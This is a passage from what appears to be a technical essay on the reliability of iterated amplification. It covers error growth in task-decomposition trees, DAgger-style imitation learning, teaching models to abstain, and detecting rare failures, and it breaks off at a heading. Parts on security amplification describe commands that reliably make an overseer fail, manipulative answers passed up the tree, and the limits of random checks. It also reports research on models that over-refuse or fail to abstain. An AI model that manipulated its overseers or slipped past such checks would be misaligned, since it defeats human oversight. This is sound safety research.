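In arithmetic and proofs, an error in a subtask almost always makes the answer that depends on it wrong. If either partial product of 384 × 19 is wrong, the total is wrong unless a second mistake cancels the first. A proof that relies on a false lemma is invalid. In both cases s is close to 1, so a large tree is reliable only if ε is very small.

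Having many weak considerations does not by itself make a judgment safer, but one-sided evidence does help. Suppose a parent goes with the majority of three considerations, each equally likely to point either way. Reversing one of them changes the verdict whenever the other two disagree, which happens half the time, so s = 0.5 and sb = 1.5. With 101 evenly balanced considerations, s falls to about 0.08, but sb rises to 8. If each of three considerations instead has a 90 percent chance of favoring the same design, the other two disagree only 18 percent of the time and sb is 0.54. So sb tends to be above the threshold when the judgments in a tree are close, and below it when they are easy.

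The closest published counterpart to sb comes from work on *debate*, a proposed training method in which two AI systems argue over a claim and human judgment settles the result. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one system splits its claim into subclaims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. An honest argument has to be *ρ-stable*, which means that for any ε, if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρε of being wrong. A proof step that needs two subclaims to both be true has ρ = 2.

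Their example of a judgment from weak evidence has ρ = 4. Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. An assistant would have to misread at least 50 of these to remove the majority. If it misread each study independently 1 percent of the time, this would practically never happen. But the definition of ρ allows mistakes to occur together. The assistant might misread 50 randomly chosen favorable studies in 4 percent of cases and none in the rest. It would still misread each favorable study only 1 percent of the time, but it would reach the wrong conclusion 4 percent of the time.

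Once mistakes can coincide like this, ρ is at least 1 for any conclusion that depends on its subclaims at all, because the damaging mistakes might always happen together. The worst-case error then grows by at least ε per level. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' theorems, the honest system's guaranteed reward shrinks as 1/ρ^(d+1). With ρ = 4 and d = 8 levels, it shrinks by a factor of 262,144.

An assistant's mistakes probably fall somewhere between fully independent and this worst case. Its subtasks go to copies of one model, which have the same blind spots and may all misread a certain kind of study. When Yu and colleagues gave every agent the same false information, accuracy fell sharply, which shows how little a group can correct when its members are wrong about the same thing. Measuring s by corrupting one answer at a time would miss these shared errors and make the tree look safer than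 it is.

Counting right final answers can also overstate how well a tree of subtasks absorbs errors. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* trained a small model to decide which player can force a win in Go on a 4 × 4 board, by calling itself on the positions that follow each move. The model reproduced the solver's full search in 91.8 percent of test positions and named the right winner in 99.2 percent, so about nine tenths of the runs that deviated from the solver's search still gave the right answer. Many of those runs were different but correct searches with no error to absorb, since a stricter check found that 96.9 percent of all runs were valid proofs of the right result. About three quarters of the remaining runs still named the right winner, but a guess between the two possible labels would be right half the time, and the paper suggests the model may have used shortcuts.

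### Errors over rounds of distillation

With distillation, X answers the top-level command in a single call, but it learned that answer from splits whose subtasks an earlier X had answered. Let δ be the chance that X's direct answer is wrong because training failed to reproduce its target. If each round handles commands one level larger than the last, the error after r rounds follows

E(r+1) = ε + δ + s·b·E(r).

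This is the recurrence for the tree with ε + δ in place of ε, so the multipliers in the table still apply. With ε = 0.0001, δ = 0.001, and a starting error of ε + δ on the smallest commands, the error after eight rounds is about 0.27 percent at s = 0.2 and 8.2 percent at s = 0.5. At s = 1, the formula gives a number above 10, so there is no guarantee in that case.

The recurrence could be too pessimistic if the wrong answers in the training data are random, because a model trained on many similar questions may learn the usual answer despite occasional bad ones. If the errors are systematic, the recurrence could be too optimistic, since X will learn them as if they were correct and repeat them consistently. Evans and colleagues left open how robust the method is to noise in the training data and to the network's own approximation errors.

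δ is also unlikely to stay constant. Evans and colleagues expect distilled programs to make larger errors on inputs unlike their training data, and X has to compress more and more work into one call in later rounds. If δ starts at 0.0001 and doubles every round, the error after eight rounds is about 3.7 percent, even at s = 0.2 and ignoring ε, compared with 0.025 percent for a constant δ. A small s limits the error X inherits from earlier rounds, but doesn't reduce the new error added in the latest round.

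AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go, shows that a system can learn from its own search for many rounds without its performance collapsing. Evans and colleagues describe its training as similar to iterated amplification, with a neural network distilling an exponentially large game tree. The network plays very well, though not perfectly. However, AlphaZero searches with a fixed game simulator, which always applies the rules correctly and determines who won. Iterated amplification has only a learned model of how a person reasons, with no comparable way to correct a mistaken view about, for example, tram maintenance.

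*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's ideas, discusses the worry that imitation might lose subtle details of what people want, and that a loss tolerable in one round could become serious over a hundred. Over 100 rounds, the recurrence is extremely sensitive to sb. The final error is about 10(ε + δ) when sb = 0.9 and about 150,000(ε + δ) when sb = 1.1, provided ε + δ is small enough that the result doesn't exceed 1. Nobody could estimate s for real tasks precisely enough to know in advance which case applies.

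The guide replies that imitation mainly gets the new model started. Further training then rewards it for behavior that the amplified system approves of, with occasional thorough audits. For instructions that pass through 100 layers of delegation, the guide relies on assistants that are cautious enough to ask the overseer whenever they are unsure. In the recurrence, such a check has to remove enough errors in each round to bring the growth factor below 1. With three subtasks per command, it must catch more than a third of the wrong answers if s = 0.5, and more than two thirds if s = 1. The auditors are mostly copies of the previous model, so they may well miss the mistakes that the new model learned from it.

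## Collecting demonstrations on the model's own commands

The calculations for call trees assume ε is fixed, but ε can rise once the assistant writes its own subcommands. DAgger, the interactive method from robotics, is meant to keep ε low on those commands too.

### The algorithm

Ross and colleagues define DAgger for a chain of T steps. Each round i has four parts:

1. Form a mixed policy. At each step the demonstrator acts with probability βᵢ, and the learner's current policy acts otherwise.
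2. Run the mixture through some complete tasks and record every state it visits.
3. Ask the demonstrator for the right action in each of those states. These answers serve only as training data, since the run is already over.
4. Add them to the data from all earlier rounds and train a new policy on the whole collection.

After the last round, keep whichever policy does best on validation tasks.

Usually β₁ = 1, so the first round is ordinary behavior cloning. After that, β can drop to zero at once or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. A gradual schedule helps when the early policies are so bad that they mostly visit states a better policy would never reach. The theory requires only that the average β approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Ross and colleagues found that dropping β to zero at once often worked best. In a Super Mario game, however, halving it each round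 did slightly better, perhaps because the demonstrator's occasional moves freed Mario from obstacles where the learner kept getting stuck.

### The same loop for a call tree

In a call tree, the state is everything that one call can see: its command, the subcommands it has already written, and the answers to them. The action is the next thing it writes, either another subcommand or a final answer. DAgger then becomes:

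1. Train H′, the model that imitates the overseer, on ordinary demonstrations.
2. Draw a top-level command of the kind that users will give, and let H′ run the whole tree. The overseer may take a fraction β of the steps.
3. Pick some of the nodes in that tree. Show the overseer exactly what H′ saw at each one, and record how the overseer would split the command or combine the answers.
4. Add these records to the data, retrain H′, and run new trees.

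Suppose H′ splits the city's cost question and writes the subcommand "Estimate maintenance" without naming a transit design. The overseer can now give two useful demonstrations. At the parent node, the overseer shows how to word the subcommand properly, and at the node below, how to respond to a command like this one, perhaps by replying that the command has to name a design.

Labeling is easier here than in robotics. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Guide Your Learner* that DAgger asks people to label actions while they are not controlling the system, so they get no direct feedback and their labels are probably worse. But a call's input is text, so the overseer can read it hours later and see everything that H′ saw.

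A tree also makes an older method practical. In *forward training*, which Ross and colleagues describe as a predecessor of DAgger, a separate policy learns each step in turn, on the states that the earlier policies produce. A chain of thousands of steps would need thousands of policies. A tree with eight levels of splitting would need only 17 stages for its 9,841 calls, if each call writes all its subcommands at once. A separate model would learn each stage, starting with the eight levels of splits from the top down, then the bottom-level answers, then the eight levels of combinations from the bottom up. However, what a model learns about splitting at one level doesn't carry over to the models for other levels.

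### Which nodes to show the overseer

Nobody can label all 9,841 nodes of every tree. Sampling nodes uniformly gives an unbiased estimate of ε, but two thirds of the labels come from the bottom level and only about one in 757 comes from the top three levels. Sampling the same number of nodes from each level corrects this imbalance, but the designer then has to weight the levels by size to recover the average ε.

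Nodes also differ in how much they affect the final answer. If a wrong answer makes its parent's answer wrong with chance s, an error k levels down makes the final answer wrong with chance of about sᵏ. With three subtasks per command, the expected damage from all errors at level k is proportional to (3s)ᵏ. At s = 0.2, the 13 nodes in the top three levels account for 79 percent of the expected damage. At s = 0.5, the bottom three levels account for 72 percent. The best nodes to label therefore depend on s. A designer could estimate a node's influence by replacing its answer and rerunning the calls above it (at most eight).

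Liu and colleagues give a theoretical basis for choosing by influence. In their method, the demonstrator takes over only where the learner's action would lower the expected result by more than a threshold p. The loss is at most pT + δεT², where δ is the share of states above the threshold and ε is the learner's error on the stored corrections. With T = 100, ε = 0.001, p = 0.001 and δ = 0.02, the bound is 0.3, compared with 10 for behavior cloning. A higher p leaves more small errors uncorrected but lowers δ. The method requires estimating how much each action matters, which is hard for a question about tram maintenance.

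Another option is to work from the top down. *Hierarchical Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Le, Jiang et al., 2018) adapts DAgger to tasks with two levels, such as leaving a building by walking to the elevator, riding down and walking out. The demonstrator first checks whether the whole task succeeded. If it failed, the demonstrator labels the choice of subtasks, then goes through the learner's subtasks in order, stopping at the first wrong choice, and gives detailed labels only for correctly chosen subtasks that the learner carried out badly. This avoids spending effort on subtasks that should never have come up.

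For a call tree, the equivalent is to skip everything below a bad split. That works if H′ eventually stops making bad splits, as it would under Le and colleagues' assumption that the learner can represent the demonstrator exactly. If H′ keeps making a few, it never learns how to handle the commands that result. Their method also relies on quick checks. It is easy to see whether a robot has reached the elevator, but checking a construction estimate may take as long as making one.

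Some of the commands on which the model is least certain will be gibberish, which is a problem for choosing commands by uncertainty. *Beyond Conservatism* (2026) compares rules for directing a learner's exploration in simulated control tasks. Using uncertainty alone could preserve early progress but hurt later performance, compared with a rule that also favored states from which the learner could return to the demonstrator's usual path. By analogy, the overseer's time is better spent on slightly odd commands than on gibberish.

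### Why the bound is uTε

Ross and colleagues' proof treats training as a game over many rounds. In each round the learner chooses a policy, and its loss is the policy's error rate on the states it then visits. A *no-regret* method is one whose average loss approaches that of the best single policy chosen in hindsight, even though the states change from round to round. Retraining on all the data so far is a no-regret method if the loss function is strongly convex, meaning it curves upward everywhere by at least a fixed amount.

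With β = 0 after the first round, the argument goes as follows:

1. Let ε be the error of the best single policy on the data from all rounds combined. Because the method has no regret, the learner's average loss is at most ε plus a term that shrinks as the rounds go on.
2. Each of those losses measures a policy on its own states. At least one policy does no worse than the average, so at least one has an error rate of about ε on the states it visits itself.
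3. Take that policy, and compare letting it act for t steps before the demonstrator takes over with letting it act for t − 1 steps. The results differ only if the policy makes a mistake at step t, and then by at most u, the most that one wrong step can cost when the demonstrator handles everything afterwards.
4. Adding up the T comparisons gives an expected extra cost of at most uTε.

The number u measures *recoverability*, and a small u means mistakes are easy to repair. With T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 0.1 if u = 1 and 0.5 if u = 5. If a mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u is as large as T and the bound is T²ε = 10, the same as for behavior cloning. The number of rounds DAgger needs also grows roughly in proportion to uT, even with unlimited data in each round.

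This ε may be larger than the one in the behavior cloning bound. It measures error on a mixture that includes all the messy states that earlier versions of the learner produced, while behavior cloning's ε measures error on clean demonstrations. Messy states may be harder to learn, and a model with limited capacity has to divide that capacity between messy and clean states. Suppose ε is 0.001 on clean demonstrations and 0.01 on the mixture. With T = 100 and u = 10, DAgger's bound and behavior cloning's bound are then both 10.

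The comparison is stricter still for a task with one final score between 0 and 1, because behavior cloning's bound is then Tε rather than T²ε. In this case u is at most 1, and DAgger has the better guarantee only if u times its ε is below behavior cloning's ε. If ε triples on the mixed data, u has to be less than a third.

### What u means in a tree

For a tree judged by its final answer, u is the most that one wrong step can reduce the chance of a right answer if the overseer takes every later step. Nothing comes after the final combination at the top, so a mistake there can't be repaired and u = 1. With 9,841 calls, uTε therefore equals the Nε of a tree in which every call has to be right.

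But the step-by-step comparison in the proof also works with a separate u for each node. Suppose a wrong answer k levels down makes the final answer wrong with probability sᵏ when the overseer combines the answers from there up. The bound is then ε(1 + 3s + (3s)² + …), or 2.47ε at s = 0.2. This is the same recurrence as for call trees, except that s now describes how well the overseer copes with wrong answers, and ε is the assistant's error rate on commands from its own trees. Demonstrations on the model's own commands can lower ε but not s, which depends on the task and the overseer.

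Whether an overseer can recover from a bad split also depends on the rules of the tree. An overseer who sees that nobody asked about maintenance can ask about it before combining the answers, so the bad split does little harm. In Christiano and colleagues' procedure, each call gets a fixed number of subcommands. If the assistant has already used them up, the overseer can only combine the existing answers.

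### When asking does not help

Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* that interaction has no advantage over behavior cloning in the worst case. They studied learners that store a separate action for each of |S| states at each time step, so a label for one state gives no information about the others. After N runs with a deterministic demonstrator, behavior cloning loses at most about |S|T²/N, and no interactive method can guarantee a better rate.

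This happens because some states never come up during the N runs. The learner doesn't know what the demonstrator would do in those states or where each action leads, so it has to guess. In the worst case, a wrong guess leads to a state that gives no reward and that even the demonstrator can't escape, so asking for advice there doesn't help.

A year later, *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues) added the assumption that one wrong step adds at most u to the loss. An interactive learner can then reduce its loss to about u|S|T/N, while every method that uses only fixed demonstrations still has a loss of |S|T²/N on some tasks, even if u = 1. Ignoring constants, with u = 1, 100 states, 100 steps and 100,000 runs, the loss is 0.1 with interaction and 10 without. Interaction therefore helps when mistakes are repairable but the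 demonstrations don't show how to repair them.

Real learners generalize from one state to another, so the number of states is less important for them than whether they can represent the demonstrator at all. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, sort imitation problems into three regimes on this basis, assuming unlimited data:

| Regime | Can the model represent the demonstrator? | Do demonstrations cover the states the learner visits? | What solves it |
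|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | More demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, though perhaps rarely | Old demonstrations plus a simulator |
| Hard | No | No | Asking the demonstrator about the learner's states |

In the Goldilocks regime, the learner visits any given state at most C times as often as the demonstrator does. Behavior cloning then loses at most the smaller of CuTε and T²ε. Spencer and colleagues show that a learner with a simulator can do better without new labels by running its current policy, finding which states come up too often, and giving more weight to old demonstrations in those states.

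An assistant that decomposes tasks has a perfect simulator, because running a call tree shows which commands arise. If vaguely worded commands make up 1 percent of an overseer's tree and 10 percent of the assistant's, C is 10 for those commands, and the designer can correct for the difference by giving the existing demonstrations of them more weight. Almost every command is a new piece of text, however, so someone has to decide which commands count as similar. If the assistant writes commands unlike anything an overseer would write, such as a request to estimate the ridership of a depot, there are no demonstrations to reweight and the problem is in the hard regime. The easy regime is ruled out because the overseer remembers an old tram project and the copies of the assistant don't. Which of the other two regimes applies depends on how far the assistant's mistakes take it from commands an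 overseer would write.

### Counting the cost of each label

Foster and colleagues showed that behavior cloning is in general as good as interaction when data is measured in whole demonstrations. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, count individual labels instead. Their version of DAgger, STAGGER, runs the current policy, picks one random state from the run, asks for one label and updates immediately. If the demonstrator is deterministic and the model can represent it, STAGGER's loss after n labels is at most about uT log|Π|/n, where |Π| is the number of candidate policies. For behavior cloning with the same number of labels, collected as complete demonstrations, the bound is RT log|Π|/n, where R is again the most at stake in one task.

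An interactive label may take c times as much effort as an ordinary one, because the demonstrator has to understand a situation that the model's commands created. STAGGER has the better guarantee if c is less than R/u. With a penalty at each of 100 steps and u = 5, R/u is 20, so interaction is worthwhile if c is below 20. With one final score, R = 1 and the limit is 1/u. In a call tree, the final combination makes u equal to 1, so Li and Zhang's theorem doesn't guarantee a saving there, although a proof that gave each node its own u might.

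There are still practical reasons to expect a saving in overseer effort. A complete overseer demonstration of the example tree takes 9,841 steps, all about one question. The same effort could supply one label from each of 9,841 different trees. Interactive labels may also take little extra effort, since an overseer who handles isolated commands always starts from the command's text, whether a person or the model wrote it.

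Li and Zhang also constructed an example in which neither source of labels is enough on its own. A driver on a cliff edge falls off after any wrong action. Occasionally the car moves to a safe slope, where a wrong action leads to a rest area, and a driver who doesn't know how to leave stays there. The demonstrator never enters the rest area, so behavior cloning cannot learn the way out. An untrained interactive learner keeps falling off the cliff before it has seen much of the road. A learner that starts with demonstrations of the cliff edge can match the demonstrator after asking a few questions about the rest area. In simulation, behavior cloning did badly even after its data covered 80 percent of the slope. The example is a reason to train an assistant on ordinary decompositions first, since the trees of an untrained H′ would contain little worth labeling.

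Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, found a different advantage. Their algorithm, OVI, only needs a model that can represent how well things would turn out after each possible action if the demonstrator took over, even if the model can't represent the demonstrator's choices. This could be much easier for task decomposition, because an overseer may choose unpredictably among ten good ways to split a question, and it is simpler to learn that all ten would work. They proved that fixed demonstrations cannot provide this advantage in general. However, OVI's guarantee requires a number of queries that grows as T⁵ divided by the fourth power of the tolerated loss. For T = 100, one final score and a tolerated loss of 0.1, that is 10¹⁴ before logarithmic factors, so the theorem doesn't help a project decide how many labels to buy.

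### What other methods ask of the demonstrator

DAgger collects one action per state and treats all disagreements with the demonstrator as equally bad. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) points out that a learner driving a car could therefore reduce its disagreements by heading off a cliff, because the demonstrator's advice in midair is always to go straight, which is easy to imitate. Christiano and colleagues guarded against a similar problem when they measured progress. Their hand-coded overseer returned a question mark whenever the answers to its subquestions were inconsistent or inconclusive, and they left question marks out of the accuracy score because these were easy to predict.

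Ross and Bagnell's method, AggreVaTe, scores each action by its consequences. The learner runs up to a random moment and tries some action, then the demonstrator finishes the task, and the system records the total loss from that moment on. This is far more work for the demonstrator. To score one split just below the top of the example tree, the overseer would have to work through at least the 3,279 calls beneath it. The scores can also be too optimistic, because the demonstrator may be much better than the learner at finishing the task. An overseer might get an excellent answer from a clever split with subquestions too difficult for the assistant, which would do better with a simpler split. Using a stronger model as the demonstrator makes such labels practical, and Li and colleagues train software agents with versions of both DAgger and AggreVaTe.

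In *human-gated* methods, a person watches the learner and takes over when something looks wrong. The labels are natural because the person is in control while giving them, but Liu and colleagues consider people too inconsistent about when they step in. Watching thousands of calls is also infeasible. *Agent-gated* methods let the learner ask for help when a state seems new or risky, which requires less human attention but misses mistakes the learner makes confidently.

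Noise injection adds mistakes to ordinary demonstrations, so it doesn't require a trained assistant. DART, a robotics method that Li and Zhang mention as a remedy for covariate shift, disturbs the demonstrator's actions during the demonstration so that the data include recoveries. For a call tree, this would mean secretly garbling some of the overseer's subcommands or the answers to them and recording how the overseer continues. This helps only if the artificial mistakes resemble those the assistant will make.

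### How much of this the 2018 procedure already does

Christiano and colleagues' training loop resembles DAgger in that H keeps giving new demonstrations as X, the model that answers subcommands, changes. But these cover only some of the inputs that can change once the assistant works alone:

| Input in use | Do H's demonstrations include it? |
|---|---|
| X's right and wrong answers | Yes, from the current X |
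| Subcommands that H′ wrote earlier in the same call | No, H wrote them all |
| Commands that H′ wrote one level up | Only if the designer's distribution D contains similar ones |
| Top-level commands from users | Only if D contains similar ones |

The gap within a single call is probably the least serious. In the 2018 experiments, each answer took 3 to 10 calls to H′, and even T²ε is only 100ε over ten steps. H′ also had to imitate only a hand-coded overseer with simple rules. The gap between levels is worse, because each level of the tree can take the commands further from anything in D. This gap affects both H′ and X, since both train only on commands from D.

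The researchers began training with small problems and raised the difficulty whenever X predicted at least 85 percent of its training answers correctly, so the distribution changed to match X's ability. But the problems still came from rules the researchers had written, so a badly worded subcommand from H′ never became a training question.

The procedure also differs from DAgger in how long it keeps data. DAgger keeps every label because the demonstrator's advice about a given state stays valid. X's targets come from Amplify(H′, X), which improves as X does, so they go out of date, and the system discards each one after about ten uses. The no-regret argument as it stands therefore doesn't apply to X, because it compares the learner with a fixed demonstrator and X's demonstrator keeps changing. The argument fits H′ better, since H's way of splitting commands need not change.

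A small change would close most of the gap. The loop already runs H′ on many commands but saves only each command and its final answer. If it also saved the subcommands, the designer could add some of them to D, for H to demonstrate on and X to practice on. The designer could also ask H to continue some of the calls that H′ had begun. Repeating this would gradually bring in commands from deeper in the tree. If half of all draws came from saved subcommands, only about 0.2 percent of the practice would be on commands eight levels down. If nine tenths did, the figure would be about 4 percent, but X would practice less on the questions people actually ask.

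## Commands the overseer cannot answer well, and failures too rare to sample

DAgger's guarantee assumes that the overseer knows how to respond to any command the assistant writes. The commands in ordinary demonstrations are sensible, but the assistant's own commands may be garbled, irrelevant to the parent task, or based on an earlier mistake, and the right response is then often unclear.

### What a good demonstration would be

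An overseer who can see the parent command could repair "Estimate maintenance", which names no transit design, by working out which design it meant. But H′ receives only the command. If H′ trains on the repaired version, it learns to pick a design whenever a command doesn't name one, and with two designs it will be wrong about half the time. The overseer and H′ therefore need to receive the same text. Either every call includes its parent's command, or the overseer works from the bare command and replies that the command must name a design.

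Other commands are well formed but useless to the parent task. "How many seats does each tram have?" is useful for estimating ridership but not construction costs, and only someone who sees the parent command can tell which is being estimated. If it is construction costs, the best response is a one-line refusal. A refusal three levels down in the example tree would save up to 364 calls. If H′ doesn't see the parent command either, it can't learn when to refuse, and it is better for the overseer to demonstrate a more useful subcommand one level up.

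A command can also rest on a false subresult. For example, an answer lower in the tree might put the cost of a tram line at a tenth of the true figure, and the overseer then has to combine it with other costs. The overseer should report the problem or ask again, but first has to notice it. That requires some knowledge of what tram lines cost, or other answers to check the figure against, such as the line's length and cost per kilometer. The question marks in Christiano and colleagues' experiments were a simple way of reporting such problems. These reports help only if the calls above can still issue subcommands to investigate. Otherwise each parent passes the question mark upward until it reaches the user, which is still better than a confident wrong answer.

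### How well demonstrators do on a learner's mistakes

People find this kind of labeling hard, at least with robots. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) had ten people each teach a robot to separate one object from a cluster, both by steering it and by labeling its own attempts afterwards, as in DAgger. With 60 attempts' worth of data, the robots succeeded 60 percent of the time when trained by steering and 40 percent when trained by labeling. Participants apparently struggled to judge corrections whose effects they couldn't see. In a simulated grid world, by contrast, random errors in the labels slowed learning but didn't change the final result. So an overseer's occasional slips may average out, but a consistent misunderstanding of the assistant's commands would not.

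Language models have similar trouble when they act as demonstrators. In *on-policy distillation*, a student model writes an attempt and a teacher model supplies probabilities for every next token. In *Meet Students Where They Are*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked teachers to finish math solutions that students had begun. One teacher, Qwen3-4B, solved 61 percent of the problems from scratch, 29 percent when it took over halfway through a student's attempt, and 22 percent when it took over after nine tenths. A second teacher fell less, from 47 percent to 37 percent at both points. Zhang and colleagues did not test the teachers continuing their own half-finished solutions, so some of the drop may come from the length of the text or the difficulty of the remaining work.

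*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that, in attempts that ended in a wrong answer, results declined markedly the later the teacher took over, which suggests that the student's mistakes cause at least part of the decline. It therefore uses the teacher's labels on the whole attempt when the student succeeds and only on the early part when it fails. Zu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *O²PD*, use labels on only the first 20 percent of every attempt. Training on that part alone also brought the student closer to the teacher later in the attempt.

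Each call in a tree starts with fresh inputs, so a demonstrator doesn't have to read thousands of words of an assistant's muddled reasoning. Mistakes still reach the demonstrator through the answers to subcommands. Skipping the later labels would avoid the least reliable ones but leave the assistant with few examples of how to recover from mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues instead trained the teacher to recover, rewarding it for reaching the right answer from a student's unfinished attempt. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher, its success rate from the halfway point rose from 29 to 50 percent, although its success rate from scratch fell by almost 7 points. Its student's average score rose from 31.5 to 35.3 percent. An overseer could likewise practice on bad commands, but the training needs problems with known answers, and transit planning has few.

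### Teaching a model to refuse

Even if the overseer refuses at the right times, the model has to learn to do the same. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that leading models of the time often answered questions that lacked necessary information or contained false assumptions. Larger models were no better, and training for reasoning made the problem worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models often failed to abstain even when they could detect that a question had no answer. Such models need practice in abstaining when they detect this.

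Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, used rewards to train models to say "I don't know" when they are likely to be wrong. A right answer gets a reward of 1, "I don't know" gets a value c between 0 and 1, and a wrong answer gets 0, so refusing has the higher expected reward when the chance of being right is below c. Standard training on this reward was brittle. In a maze task, the agent never tried to reach the goal at any tested c of 0.3 or higher. A modified objective, which keeps pushing the model to succeed even when success is rare, worked much better. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, its most cautious setting cut wrong answers from 79.1 to 8.9 percent and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points.

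These figures imply that the cautious model declined at least 73 percent of the problems. In a call tree, a parent that got so many refusals would have little to combine and would need to split the refused commands further. Splitting is often the best demonstration anyway. An overseer who can answer a construction question from experience should still split it if the assistant can't answer it directly.

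### Inputs that reliably cause failure

Some commands may make the overseer fail every time. Christiano distinguishes these from random lapses, such as a person behaving badly on one day in a million. Several copies of the same person can outvote a random lapse, but a clever manipulative argument would persuade all of them. DAgger makes this worse because the model trains on the overseer's bad response and learns to reproduce it. Faithful copying doesn't count as an error, so ε could be zero even in a system that fails whenever such a command appears.

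Christiano calls the problem of making such inputs harder to find *security amplification*. The proposed method splits up the input as well as the task, so no copy of the overseer reads a whole message. One copy sees a word, another sees that a sentence has certain parts, and each can ask the others about the parts they hold. If a particular phrase makes the overseer fail, an attacker can no longer just send that phrase, but has to get the copies to produce it while they work.

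The argument depends on commands becoming simpler further down the tree. Christiano imagines a person picking commands at random, half the time by picking a random subcommand of another random command. The less likely a command is to be picked, the more complex it is. A subcommand that could have come from many parents is relatively likely, and so relatively simple. With 16 subcommands per command, a subcommand is simpler than its parent if it leaves out about 5 bits of information about the parent, since log₂(2 × 16) = 5. If splitting continues until every command is simpler than the simplest successful attack, nobody in the tree sees an attack.

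People could search for attacks among the simplest commands in advance. Christiano estimates that one person could generate about 200,000 test commands a year. He would feel fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ simple commands contains no attack, but not a set of 10³⁰. The low-bandwidth overseer that Saunders describes has about 10⁸ possible inputs. Testing them all at this rate would take about 500 person-years, which is expensive but possible.

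Splitting inputs into small pieces has serious limits. A person who translates French by ear can't explain the skill as a set of small steps, so translation gets worse when no one is allowed to read a whole sentence. Some judgments rest on intuitions that can't be broken down, and an attacker could target them. An argument might also stay convincing at every level of analysis and still be wrong. Splitting removes only weaknesses that come from the human, and training can add new ones to the model. Christiano later concluded that this way of splitting inputs can't work on its own.

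### How many checks a rare failure takes

A designer could try to show that bad commands are rare instead of searching for them. Suppose the overseer checks n random steps from the assistant's own trees and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls below 5 percent once p exceeds about 3/n. So n checks without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence.

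Ruling out a failure rate of one in 9,841 calls, or one per tree, takes about 29,500 checks with no failures. At 15 minutes each, the least time Saunders's high-bandwidth overseer gets, that is nearly four years of full-time work. A single failure among the checks raises the number needed to about 46,700. At a rate of one failure per 9,841 calls, a tree still has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one. If every call has to be right, showing that a tree has a 90 percent chance of success takes about 280,000 checks with no failures, or 35 years.

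These numbers fall steeply if parents can absorb errors. With s = 0.2 and the same error rate at every level, an ε of 4 percent keeps the error at the top below 10 percent, and 74 clean checks are enough to establish that ε is that low. With s = 0.5, about 2,240 clean checks are needed. But the most worrying rare failures are those that a parent is unlikely to absorb, such as an answer that manipulates the calls above it.

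The checks must use commands the model wasn't trained on, because it may do better on those it has seen, and each retrained model needs its own checks. The overseer also has to judge very accurately. Wrongly flagging one good step in a thousand would produce about 30 false alarms in 29,500 checks, and each alarm needs a second look. Wrongly passing bad steps is worse, since an overseer who falls for a manipulative command will mark the assistant's equally bad response as correct. Random checks also don't protect against someone who searches for a bad command.

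### Asking before acting

An agent-gated learner asks for help when it is unsure, so it needs a way to measure its uncertainty. ThriftyDAgger, a robotics method that *Physical AI* describes, checks for disagreement among several trained policies and for tasks that seem likely to fail. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, formalized asking for help when there is disagreement, with guarantees for a learner that can never start over after a mistake.

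The learner begins with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each. It then works as follows:

1. Update the weights using only the actions that the demonstrator chose.
2. Rank the models by weight, and keep each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of itself and all the models above it. A smaller α keeps more models.
3. For each possible action, find the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives it.
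4. Take each action with that lowest probability, and use whatever probability is left over to ask the demonstrator.

Suppose one model assigns a 70 percent probability to the overseer splitting the cost question by type of cost and 30 percent to splitting it by year, while another assigns 50 percent to each. The lowest probabilities are 50 percent for the split by type and 30 percent for the split by year. The assistant chooses each split with that probability and asks the overseer the remaining 20 percent of the time. As long as the true model stays in the set, the assistant never takes an action on its own with a higher probability than the overseer would.

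Cohen and colleagues tested the method on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. The learner considered about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked for help 487 times on average, about 4 percent of the times a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

The guarantees are much weaker than this result suggests. If w is the prior weight of the true model, that model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w. The expected sum of the cubes of the query probabilities is at most |A|α⁻³(24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of actions. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model stays in the set with probability at least 99 percent, but the limit on the sum is about 4.8 × 10¹⁵. A learner could query with 10 percent probability at every step for more than 10¹⁸ steps without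 exceeding that limit. Another theorem shows that an event sufficiently unlikely under the demonstrator remains unlikely under the learner, but the bound tightens very slowly as the event becomes rarer.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that one of their models has to match the demonstrator exactly and that α is hard to choose without knowing w. Some such assumption seems unavoidable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, similar to calculating the chance that every step in a call tree is right. They prove that in general a learner either asks constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the possible mentors are simple enough to learn in the usual online setting, both the rate of asking and the shortfall compared with the mentor can approach zero. *Safe Learning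 Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends this to learners that also have to earn rewards. None of these methods protects against a command that makes the overseer fail, because the assistant would ask and then follow the bad advice.

### How the number of questions grows

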